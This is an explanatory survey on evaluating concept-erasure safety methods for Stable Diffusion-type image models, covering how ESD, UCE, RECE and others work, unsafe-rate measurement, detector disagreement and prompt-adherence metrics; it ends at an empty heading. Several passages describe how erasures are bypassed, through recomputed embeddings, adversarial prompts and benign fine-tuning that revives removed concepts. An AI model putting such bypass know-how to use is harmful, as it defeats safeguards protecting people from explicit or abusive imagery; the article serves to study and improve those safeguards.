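# Measuring safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness together in image-generation models

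## How image models are made safer, and why one number cannot judge the result

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known open models are the Stable Diffusion family, whose weights (the learned numbers that fix what the network computes) anyone can download, run at home and retrain. Developers train text-to-image models on captioned images from the web. The early versions of Stable Diffusion used more than two billion. Such collections contain pornography, gore and copyrighted art, and the models reproduce some of it, at times without any request. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion prompts that paired the word "body" with the adjective for each of 50 countries. A nudity detector flagged 35% of the pictures on average, and more than 75% of those for Japan. Lawmakers have begun to act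 on the worst uses. A European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, has applied since December 2026.

Researchers have developed many methods to stop a model from producing harmful pictures. Applying one turns the original model, called the base model, into a safety-aligned model. A method that targets one chosen concept, such as nudity or a named cartoon character, is called concept erasure or, in many papers, unlearning. Judging whether a method worked is harder than counting the harmful pictures that remain, partly because of how these models work.

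### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder, as Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out. The text encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model that places pictures and their captions close together in one space of vectors. It turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the embedding $c$. The denoising network does the main work. During training, a developer compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers (the latent), adds a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$, and adjusts the network until it predicts that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption. Training minimises

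$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the noise level and $\theta$ stands for the weights. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this step by step. The decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels.

A prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes clearly. Each region of the partly generated image yields a query vector $q$. Each word's embedding $c$ yields a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. The layer compares queries with keys to map how strongly each word affects each region, then mixes the values in those proportions. Every word of the prompt passes through $W_k$ and $W_v$, so these two matrices are an obvious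 place to intervene.

One more ingredient matters for what follows. At each step the program runs the network twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term gives a direction towards the prompt, and several safety methods reverse such a direction for an unwanted concept.

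Newer models change parts of this design. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL use a U-Net, a convolutional network, for denoising. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces it with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and trains it by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which the noisy latent should move) instead of the noise. Older safety methods do not automatically work on the new design. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls *Erased Stable Diffusion* (ESD), one of the earliest and most cited methods, fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. However, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) rewrites ESD's training objective for velocities, and *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) reports ESD results on Stable Diffusion 3. Results labelled "ESD" on a new architecture therefore probably come from a variant of the published method. According to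 *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), methods that directly edit $W_k$ and $W_v$ transfer to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Much of the evidence still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022.

### Where safety methods act

The most direct remedy is to remove unsafe images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a test set from the *Safe Latent Diffusion* paper. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0.

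Filters take less work because they leave the model unchanged and check only the prompt or the finished picture. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, a classifier that examines each finished picture and replaces explicit ones with a black image. That can work on a company's server, but the owner of a downloaded copy can switch it off. Filters that check the prompt's wording have another weakness, because toxic wording is only loosely related to harmful pictures. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored prompts for toxicity and had experts label the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from them. Every prompt in their 4chan collection scored as highly toxic, but only 23% of the pictures were unsafe. In the I2P collection, under 2% of prompts scored that high, yet 41% of the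 pictures were unsafe.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) intervenes during generation. At each step it makes a third noise prediction, conditioned on a list of unwanted concepts ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and steers the image away from them. To preserve the overall composition, it applies the correction only after a few warm-up steps, and only to parts of the latent where the prompt would push the image towards those concepts. SLD needs no training. It also changes no weights, so the owner of a downloaded copy can leave it out, just like the safety checker.

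ESD makes the same kind of steering permanent. It keeps a frozen copy of the base model, $\theta^*$, and runs it with the unwanted concept $c$ as the prompt and again with no prompt. The difference between the two noise predictions, $d$, is the direction towards the concept. ESD then trains a second copy so that its own prediction for $c$ matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\, d.$$

The minus sign turns guidance towards the concept into guidance away from it, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Training takes 1,000 steps and uses only images the model itself generates. The user chooses which layers to train. ESD-x trains only cross-attention, so the effect depends largely on the concept's name appearing in the prompt, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes the concept more globally, which suits erasing nudity, since many prompts lead to nudity without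 mentioning it. But this broader removal also changed other painters' styles when Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training. It looks for a new matrix $W$, replacing $W_k$ or $W_v$, that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

The first sum maps each concept in the erase list $E$ to a harmless stand-in $c_i^*$, so "nudity", for example, gets the keys and values of an empty prompt. The second sum penalizes changes to the keys and values of concepts in a preserve list $P$. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute.

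The edit can also be bypassed. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a UCE-edited model produced landscapes for the prompt "nudity", but produced nudes again when given a different embedding $c'$, calculated so that $W^{\text{new}}c'$ nearly equals $W^{\text{old}}c$. Their method, RECE, also erases $c'$ and repeats the search, all in about three seconds. On the I2P prompts, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the base model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

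A model can also pick up a concept from neighbouring words, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model could still generate a puppy after the embedding of the word "puppy" was replaced. MACE therefore edits how the surrounding words enter cross-attention before it deals with the target word. It then trains a LoRA, a small add-on made of two thin matrices, for each target concept and merges up to 100 of these LoRAs into the model.

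Other methods differ mainly in how they try to protect everything else. SPM, from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), leaves the original weights untouched and adds tiny adapters that respond to related prompts. *SalUn*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), changes only the weights that matter most for the concept. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) noticed that the training signals for erasing and preserving often conflict, and built EraseDiff to find updates that serve both. *Receler*, by Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), trains a small eraser against prompts designed to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn also trains against such prompts, but in the text encoder, so it alters the embedding before the denoising network receives it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*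 (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when applied there. According to *EMMA* (2025), Forget-Me-Not (FMN) works on the attention map and needs no stand-in concept.

| Method | What it changes | How it works | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network | Trains predictions to point away from the concept | Gandikota and colleagues |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | Solves one equation that maps the concept to a harmless one | Gandikota and colleagues |
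| RECE | Key and value matrices | Repeats UCE on embeddings that still produce the concept | Gong and colleagues |
| MACE | Key and value matrices | Edits neighbouring words, then merges one LoRA per concept | Lu and colleagues |
| SPM | Added adapters | Adds a correction when the prompt relates to the concept | Lyu and colleagues |
| SalUn | Selected weights | Retrains only the weights most tied to the concept | Fan and colleagues |
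| EraseDiff | Denoising network | Treats erasing and preserving as one constrained problem | Wu and colleagues |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Trains against prompts that revive the concept | Kim and Qi |
| FMN | Cross-attention layers | Pushes attention to the concept's words towards zero | *EMMA* |
| SLD | No weights | Steers each generation step away from listed concepts | Schramowski and colleagues |
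| Receler | Added eraser | Trains against reviving prompts and limits side effects | Huang and colleagues |

Published papers group these methods in conflicting ways, so the labels deserve little weight. For example, Alam and colleagues classify RECE as an edit to the prompt's embedding and UCE as an edit to the model's weights, although RECE repeatedly applies UCE's weight edit.

### Why a single measurement misleads

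The usual test of a safety method is the unsafe rate, the share of pictures generated from a fixed set of harmful prompts that a detector or a person labels harmful. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure is inadequate alone, because a model that outputs only black pictures has an unsafe rate of zero but is useless. Real methods come close to this. In the paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, EraseDiff removed nudity for all 200 test prompts, but the score on harmless prompts that asked for a single object fell from 0.925 for the base model to 0.056.

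An evaluation must therefore also test harmless prompts, and it must measure image quality separately from prompt adherence, meaning how fully a picture shows what its prompt asked for, because a picture can look fine and show the wrong thing. In the same study, AdvUnlearn had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is better when lower, of 18.48, only slightly worse than the base model's 17.87. But its score for giving objects the colours named in the prompt fell by about half, from 0.357 to 0.171. Measuring FID alone would have missed most of the damage.

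At the opposite extreme, an unmodified base model keeps all its prompt adherence and image quality but is no safer. A ranking by usefulness alone would therefore reward methods that barely change the model. FMN had a slightly better FID than the base model in this study (17.71), but it removed nudity for only 32% of the prompts.

A model can pass all of these tests on release day and still fail later. Owners of open models routinely do benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, for example to add a new style or language. Alam and colleagues imagine a provider who erases nudity and later fine-tunes the model on classical sculpture or beach photographs. In their experiments, harmless retraining often brought back harmful output while image quality held steady or improved, so the usual quality checks would not have caught the problem. ESD was one of the methods that failed,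 although its inventors had presented its removal of concepts as permanent. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) suggests a possible reason, which is that some methods steer generation away from a concept while others destroy the model's ability to produce it. If the ability is still there, later training may well uncover it.

These cases give the four properties that a joint evaluation has to measure: safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness to benign fine-tuning. Many papers instead use "robustness" to mean resistance to prompts designed by attackers, which requires a different test. The four properties are not exhaustive. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also covers closely related concepts, prompts in other languages and the computation required.

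### How evaluation widened

I2P, which appeared at a major computer-vision conference in 2023, essentially measures only how often a model's pictures turn out inappropriate. In the same year Lee and colleagues released HEIM, the *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, which rated models on twelve aspects, including image quality, alignment with the prompt, toxicity and efficiency. HEIM was much broader, but it tested image models in general, and *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that it reused I2P for toxicity. T2ISafety itself divides fairness, toxicity and privacy into 44 categories. Other benchmarks test the safety methods themselves. HUB, by Moon and colleagues, tests seven of them from six perspectives, with about 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, where the papers that introduced such methods had often used between one and 50. Moon and colleagues found no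 method that was best on every criterion. Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. Their overview table does not list HUB as testing robustness or the preservation of unrelated concepts, though the published HUB tests both, so such tables need checking against the originals. In late 2025 SPQR added benign fine-tuning to the tests and combined safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness into one score. In 2026 Koma and colleagues tested 17 methods and variants on prompts with several objects, colours and positions.

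## Measuring how often harmful images appear

The unsafe rate is a simple fraction. An evaluator decides which harms to test, collects prompts likely to produce them, generates images, and runs a detector on each one. If $D(x_i)$ is 1 when the detector labels image $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ images

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(x_i).$$

Changing the prompt set or the detector can shift the share of images flagged as unsafe by more than the safety method does, so that figure means little unless the reader knows both.

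### Choosing the harms and the prompts

Evaluators differ on which kinds of harm to measure. The I2P prompts cover seven: sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking images, illegal activity, harassment and hate. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, which include animal cruelty and disasters and separate nudity from other sexual content. SPQR breaks its results down by nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood. Some of T2ISafety's categories concern fairness, which can usually be judged only across many images. None of these sets of categories is a legal test. Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully test for child sexual abuse material, for example, so their unsafe rates are no evidence about it.

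Some prompt categories produce acceptable images much less often than others. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 60 prompts from each I2P category. Their automated judge found 68.3% of the images acceptable for the sexual prompts and 15.0% for the shocking ones. An average over categories therefore depends on how many prompts each category contributes.

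The wording of the prompts matters at least as much. I2P prompts often lead to harmless pictures. Moon and colleagues point out that in the original I2P results, a nudity detector gave only 2.8% of the images a nudity probability above 50%. For HUB they had a language model write new prompts in two steps. The model first listed attributes of a harm (for violence, "war", "murder" and "bloodshed") and then wrote prompts that combined up to three of them, which gave about 10,000 prompts per concept. Moon and colleagues then compared the two prompt sets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same detector, Q16, for both. Some of the resulting unsafe rates were:

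| Model | I2P prompts | HUB prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.339 | 0.647 |
| SLD | 0.160 | 0.339 |
| Receler | 0.173 | 0.272 |
| ESD | 0.189 | 0.343 |
| MACE | 0.274 | 0.344 |
| UCE | 0.356 | 0.603 |

The base model's rate of harmful images nearly doubles from I2P to HUB's prompts. MACE reduces harmful images by about a fifth on I2P and by almost half on HUB's prompts. UCE does slightly worse than the base model on one set and slightly better on the other. The best method changes from SLD on I2P to Receler on HUB's prompts.

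Even a selection from within one set can have this effect. Kil and colleagues took the 60 prompts in each I2P category that ranked highest on Q16. On these, Q16 flagged between 53% and 87% of the base model's images in the six categories where they used it, far above the 34% that Moon and colleagues found for I2P as a whole. (The two groups used different model versions, and possibly different thresholds, so selection may not explain the whole gap.)

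The widest spread in results comes from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on five sets of unsafe prompts. One classifier labelled 1.2% of the images unsafe for prompts taken from 4chan posts, 10.7% for a sample of I2P, and 41.0% for short template prompts that state the harm outright. The model often produced garbled images for the 4chan prompts, and garbled images tend to pass as safe, so the 1.2% figure doesn't show that the model handles abusive language well.

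SPQR draws mainly on ViSU, a collection released with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe content. It also uses I2P and a set of adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past safety measures. Adding adversarial prompts or removing harmless ones makes a test harder. The test set of Friedrich and colleagues has 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 unsafe or adversarial ones. One of their models produced unsafe images for 1.2% of the safe prompts and 18.3% of the others, or 16.6% overall. With equal numbers of each kind, its overall rate would have been just under 10%.

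### Generating the images

A number called the seed determines the random noise from which each image starts. Evaluators usually give the base model and the safety-aligned model the same seed for each prompt, so both start from the same noise, which removes one source of chance from the comparison.

Testing a prompt with a single seed doesn't show how often it would fail with other seeds. Friedrich and colleagues took a model trained on data from which they had removed the unsafe images and gave it 256 of their prompts, with 16 seeds each. None of the 16 images was unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some were for 40%, and all were for 2%. About 15.6% of all the images were unsafe, but roughly 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. The first figure describes a single attempt, while a user who can retry faces something closer to the second. Most papers report the first, and results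 from different tables are comparable only if they use the same measure.

### What the detectors respond to

NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, finds exposed body parts in an image and gives each a confidence score. The evaluator chooses the threshold for that score. Kil and colleagues set it at 0.8, above the default, because lower values produced many false alarms. Even at 0.8, they show NudeNet flagging swimwear and athletic clothing. Papers also count different things. On I2P, Gong and colleagues counted exposed body parts, whereas Gandikota and colleagues counted flagged images, so their figures are not comparable.

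Q16 covers harm more broadly. It uses CLIP to compare an image with learned descriptions of inappropriate content, again with an adjustable threshold. It was not designed specifically for nudity, so many papers use it with NudeNet. Earlier research had found Q16 unreliable, so Alam and colleagues replaced it with LlavaGuard, but HUB's harmful-content results still depend on Q16.

LlavaGuard is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It applies a safety policy with nine categories and classifies each image as safe or unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 and LlamaGuard 3 Vision are also vision-language models specialised for moderation. These models often have no threshold to set, but the policy similarly affects how many images they flag, since a broader definition of "violence" covers more images.

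A general vision-language model can also label images if the evaluator writes the instructions, which is useful for concepts that have no detector of their own. For cartoon characters and art styles, Moon and colleagues show such a model three reference images generated by the base model, then ask it to reason step by step about whether the new image contains the same concept. InternVL was correct for 83.2% of images of Disney characters and 82.5% of images in a set of art styles, while Qwen2.5-VL was correct for 85.1% and 76.1%. These error rates, about 15% to 24%, are large compared with the differences between many methods. Detectors of bodies or blood will also miss harmful content in a document or diagram.

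### How far detectors disagree

Friedrich and colleagues offer the largest comparison. They trained copies of one image model on data with different shares of unsafe images, and used four automated judges: LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2, LlamaGuard 3 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. The judges labelled the 7.94 million synthetic training images, 1.5 million real photographs from the web, and 10,000 images generated by the model whose training data LlavaGuard had filtered. The shares they flagged were:

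| Judge | Training images | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% | 16.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.43% | 1.18% | 9.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.76% | 3.38% | 9.2% |

On the training images, the highest rate reported by any judge is more than ten times the lowest. LlamaGuard 3 flagged by far the most training images but tied for the lowest rate on the generated ones, so how strict a judge appears depends on the images being judged. This means a constant factor can't convert one judge's results into another's.

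The ranking of models varied less between judges than the absolute rates did. With all four judges, the model trained on filtered data had the lowest unsafe rate, and the rate increased as the share of unsafe training images rose from 0% to 1.2% and then 5%. So a comparison between similar models can stay the same under a different judge even when the absolute rates change.

A common way to deal with imperfect detectors is to use two and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. This catches more harmful images but also adds false alarms. If two detectors each miss 20% of harmful images and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ but wrongly flag $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. In Friedrich and colleagues' data, at least one of the four judges flagged 6.1% of the real photographs. The four separate rates add up to 6.57%,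 so the judges rarely flagged the same photograph. When judges overlap this little, an "either" rule nearly adds their rates together.

Comparing detectors' labels with human labels gives a better idea of which detector to trust. Leng and colleagues had two annotators label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement), and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, which is poor for a two-way choice. A classifier from the earlier *Unsafe Diffusion* paper matched on 73.5%, and a service called Moderation API on 89.2%.

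How often a model agrees with people also depends on the type of harm. Kil and colleagues compared the judgments of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, with labels from 20 people. The model agreed with them on 93.0% of the images for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment, and on 82.6% overall. Harassment depends on context and on the relationship between the people pictured, which a single image may not show. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL had to pick the safer image in each of 672 pairs. It was right 94.7% of the time when it made a choice, but only 41.8% of the time when ties were counted as errors, which implies that it gave both images the same score in more than half of the pairs.

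### Correcting for detector errors

Once the error rates of a detector are known, simple arithmetic shows what they do to an unsafe rate. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful images. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful images that the detector misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless images that it flags. The observed rate is then

$$q = p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}.$$

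To measure these errors for SPQR, Alam and colleagues had three annotators label 250 images from the five harm categories, then compared the majority vote with the combined output of NudeNet and LlavaGuard. The false positive rate was 0.10 and the false negative rate was 0.11. The F1 score, which balances missed images against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, averaged 0.87 over the categories. The detectors did worst on violence, with a false positive rate of 0.14 and a false negative rate of 0.17.

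Suppose that 5% of a model's images are truly harmful. The detector then reports

$$0.05 \times 0.89 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.1395,$$

or about 14%. Roughly two thirds of the flagged images are false alarms. For a rare harm, the false positive rate matters far more than the false negative rate, because there are so many harmless images to misjudge.

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

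With SPQR's error rates, the denominator is 0.79, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 7.9 points, and their ranking would stay the same. This holds only if the detector has the same error rates on both models' images, which is doubtful when one model has been changed so that its images look different.

SPQR's own results show that error rates change from one set of images to another. Four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (STEREO, Scissorhands, MACE and SalUn) have safety scores between 0.992 and 0.998, or unsafe rates of 0.2% to 0.8%. If the false positive rate were still 10%, as it was in validation, even a model that never produced a harmful image would have an unsafe rate of about 10%, and the correction formula would give these four methods a negative share of harmful images. The false positive rate on their test images must therefore have been below 1%.

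Sampling error in the validation cannot explain the gap. The published F1 scores and error rates imply that about 150 of the 250 images were harmless, so the 10% estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way. More likely, the validation set contained many borderline pictures while the test images were mostly easy cases. Similarly, LlavaGuard flagged only 0.5% to 1.5% of the images from Friedrich and colleagues' safe prompts. But Alam and colleagues describe their validation images as in-distribution, which weakens this explanation. They also do not specify how they combined the two detectors, and requiring both to flag an image would produce fewer false alarms.

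Nobody can therefore correct the four methods' scores with the published error rates, but this doesn't mean that the methods are unsafe. To correct the scores, an evaluator would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged images by hand for each model in the comparison.

### How much a rate varies by chance

A perfect detector would still leave sampling error, because any test uses a limited number of images. For a measured share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% interval is

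$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Koma and colleagues tested nudity removal on 200 prompts. With that sample, a success rate of 93.5% has an interval of about ±3.4 points, so a method at 91% and another at 95% may not differ. The formula for this interval fails when the success rate is 0% or 100%, because it gives a width of zero. When a method has no failures in $n$ prompts, a useful rule is that its true failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$. EraseDiff had no failures in 200 prompts, so its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

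Many published comparisons use small prompt sets. In one test by Kil and colleagues, with 142 adversarial nudity prompts, their method EBSG scored 97.2% and the best competing method that needs no training scored 92.3%. That is a difference of seven images, and treating the two results as independent gives a margin of error of about ±5 points, slightly more than the gap. Kil and colleagues repeated the test three times and got averages of 96.9% and 91.1%, which makes a real difference more likely.

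Generating more images per prompt reduces uncertainty less than it seems to. Friedrich and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 15.58% ± 1.11 for the 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. The margin of ±1.11 is what the formula gives for 4,096 independent images. But the images were not independent, since more than half of the prompts never produced an unsafe image. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for estimating the unsafe rate on new prompts.

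Training adds another source of variation. Friedrich and colleagues trained the model on filtered data five times with different training seeds, then generated 10,000 images from each copy with each of five generation seeds. The unsafe rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, although sampling error alone would explain less than one point either way. The first row and first column of the published grid are identical, so some entries may be copying errors. Results from other safety methods that involve training presumably also vary between training runs, and this variation can't be measured from a single run.

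### When the detector is part of the method

Some safety methods use a detector to filter training data or steer generation. If researchers then use the same detector to evaluate the results, the method may have reduced only the harm that the detector detects and left the harm it misses.

Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard both to remove unsafe images from their training data and to grade the models' output, so its ratings could have overstated the benefit of filtering. Those ratings showed the unsafe rate falling from 20.6% to 16.6%, a relative drop of 19%. Ratings from the three judges not used for filtering showed drops of 16%, 16% and 23%, so the improvement was not limited to LlavaGuard's ratings.

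The results of Kil and colleagues include a more worrying case, in which the choice of judge changes which method looks safer. They combined SAFREE, which removes harmful meaning from the prompt's embedding, with SGF, an add-on that steers generation away from harmful examples and, in their set-up, uses NudeNet while it generates. On 151 adversarial nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of the images from this combination and 9.3% of those from EBSG. Qwen3-VL labelled 25.8% of the combination's images as full violations, but only 2.6% of EBSG's.

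Circularity may explain this, but the evidence is mixed. Another add-on, Safe Denoiser, also uses NudeNet, yet NudeNet flagged more images with it (35.1%) than with SAFREE alone (29.1%). Kil and colleagues also wrote the instructions for the Qwen3-VL judge that favours their method, and they acknowledge that a difference in ranking does not show which judge is right. A detector that had no role in the method would be more convincing than NudeNet or the Qwen3-VL judge, and a hand-labelled sample would be better still.

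### Images that are safe because they show nothing

Most detectors pass any image without recognisable content, such as an all-black picture. On 50 of the 4chan prompts, Leng and colleagues found that 80.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, showing meaningless pixels or fragments of text. Across the seven models in the study, Moderation API passed 99.4% of the damaged images from these prompts as safe. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the Stable Diffusion images were still damaged, so the model was failing to understand the sentences, not refusing the content. With prompts translated into Chinese, the same model had an unsafe rate of zero, for much the same reason.

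Safety methods can create the same false impression. On 79 adversarial nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged only 8.9% of the images from a model treated with RECE. The Qwen3-VL judge classified none of the images as a full violation, but it classified 45.6% as having no relevant content, which for nudity prompts means no recognisable person.

Kil and colleagues designed their judge so that broken images don't count as successes. It gives each image one of four labels: safe, partial violation, full violation, or not relevant. Their safety rate is the share of images labelled safe or partial violation. RECE scores 54.4% on the 79 prompts by this measure, while NudeNet's figure would suggest about 91%.

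The new score can also be misread. None of the images in the remaining 45.6% was a full violation, so that figure is not an unsafe rate. Some images labelled not relevant are good pictures. UCE's landscapes for the prompt "nudity" would presumably get this label, although many people would consider them a success. Counting partial violations towards the safety rate also raises it considerably. For self-harm, EBSG has a safety rate of 58.3%, but only 10.0% of its images were labelled safe and the other 48.3% were partial violations. Across all seven I2P categories, leaving out partial violations lowers its average from 73.6% to 57.4%.

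An image counts as relevant if it shows the kind of content the category concerns, such as a person for nudity, even if it doesn't match the rest of the prompt. For example, an image of a clothed woman in a kitchen counts as a success even if the prompt asked for two men on a beach.

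## Measuring whether harmless prompts are still followed

Evaluators measure prompt adherence mostly on harmless prompts, and compare the safety-aligned model with its base model. They usually use CLIPScore, which gives a single score for how well the whole image matches the whole prompt. Structured evaluation checks each object, attribute, count and relation separately, and researchers who use it have found worse prompt adherence in models whose CLIPScore had barely changed.

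### CLIPScore

CLIP turns a text into one vector, $c$, and a picture into another, $v$. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0), \qquad \cos(c,v)=\frac{c\cdot v}{\|c\|\,\|v\|}.$$

"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports that the cosine generally stays between 0 and about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches it to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The safety papers discussed below evidently leave the factor out, and some multiply the cosine by 100, so a reported 26.5 means a cosine of 0.265.

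Hessel and colleagues built the score to grade captions for existing photographs, and it is good at detecting a wrong object in a caption. They tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Counts, relations and combinations of colours are harder for CLIP to capture. It was trained on 400 million web pictures to raise the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lower the similarity to other pictures' captions. Most of those other captions describe different things, so recognising the main objects is usually enough to tell them apart. Training therefore probably did little to make the model record which object was red and which was yellow. "A red flower and a yellow vase" and "a yellow flower and a red vase" contain the same words, and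 a vector that mainly records which things and colours are present will hardly distinguish them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, also suspect that compressing everything into one vector is the main problem.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images with two automatic verdicts. One came from CLIPScore, using the pass mark that suited it best on each task, and the other from the paper's own method, which uses an object detector. CLIPScore agreed with the annotators on 80% of the images and GenEval on 83%, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The gap was much larger on counting, where GenEval's agreement was 22 points higher. CLIPScore was slightly ahead on prompts with a single object, or a single object in a given colour. So CLIP can recognise a colour but has trouble matching several colours to the right objects.

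### Checking a prompt piece by piece

Take the prompt "a photo of three dogs" and suppose that the model draws two.

To compute a TIFA score, a language model first lists the elements of the prompt: "photo", "three" and "dogs". It then writes two questions about each. For "three" these are "are there three dogs?", with the choices yes and no, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the evaluator discards any on which the two models disagree. Finally, a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about pictures, looks at the generated image. The score is the share of the $N$ questions for which its answer $\hat a_i$ matches the expected answer $a_i$:

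$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

If all six questions remain, the picture of two dogs should fail the two questions about the number and pass the other four, for a score of 0.67.

Hu and colleagues published 4,081 prompts with 25,829 ready-made questions in 12 categories. On 800 images, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60 for TIFA scores and 0.33 for CLIPScore. VQA models make mistakes, though. The best one they tested agreed with people on 84.5% of the questions, and even real photographs did not get a perfect score.

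GenEval checks images with an object detector rather than with questions. The detector outlines every object it recognises, and for counting prompts the program keeps only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9. There is no partial credit, so if the prompt asked for three dogs and the program finds two, the image scores 0. For prompts about position ("to the left of"), the program compares the centres of the two objects. For colours, it cuts each object out, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting colour name. This is a sensible use of CLIP, because it only has to match one colour to one object.

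GenEval has 553 prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (two objects in different colours). Its detector recognises 80 kinds of everyday object and is less accurate on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind. A safety method that made pictures look more like drawings could therefore lower a model's GenEval score even when the pictures matched their prompts.

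The third common benchmark is *T2I-CompBench++*, by Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023). It has 1,000 prompts for each of eight skills, 300 of them for testing. For a prompt like "three dogs", it also relies on an object detector. It uses a VQA model to check colours, shapes and textures, and estimates depth to check relations such as "behind". Most of its prompts name at least two objects, so it tests the combinations where CLIPScore is weakest.

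### Where these tools stand in 2026

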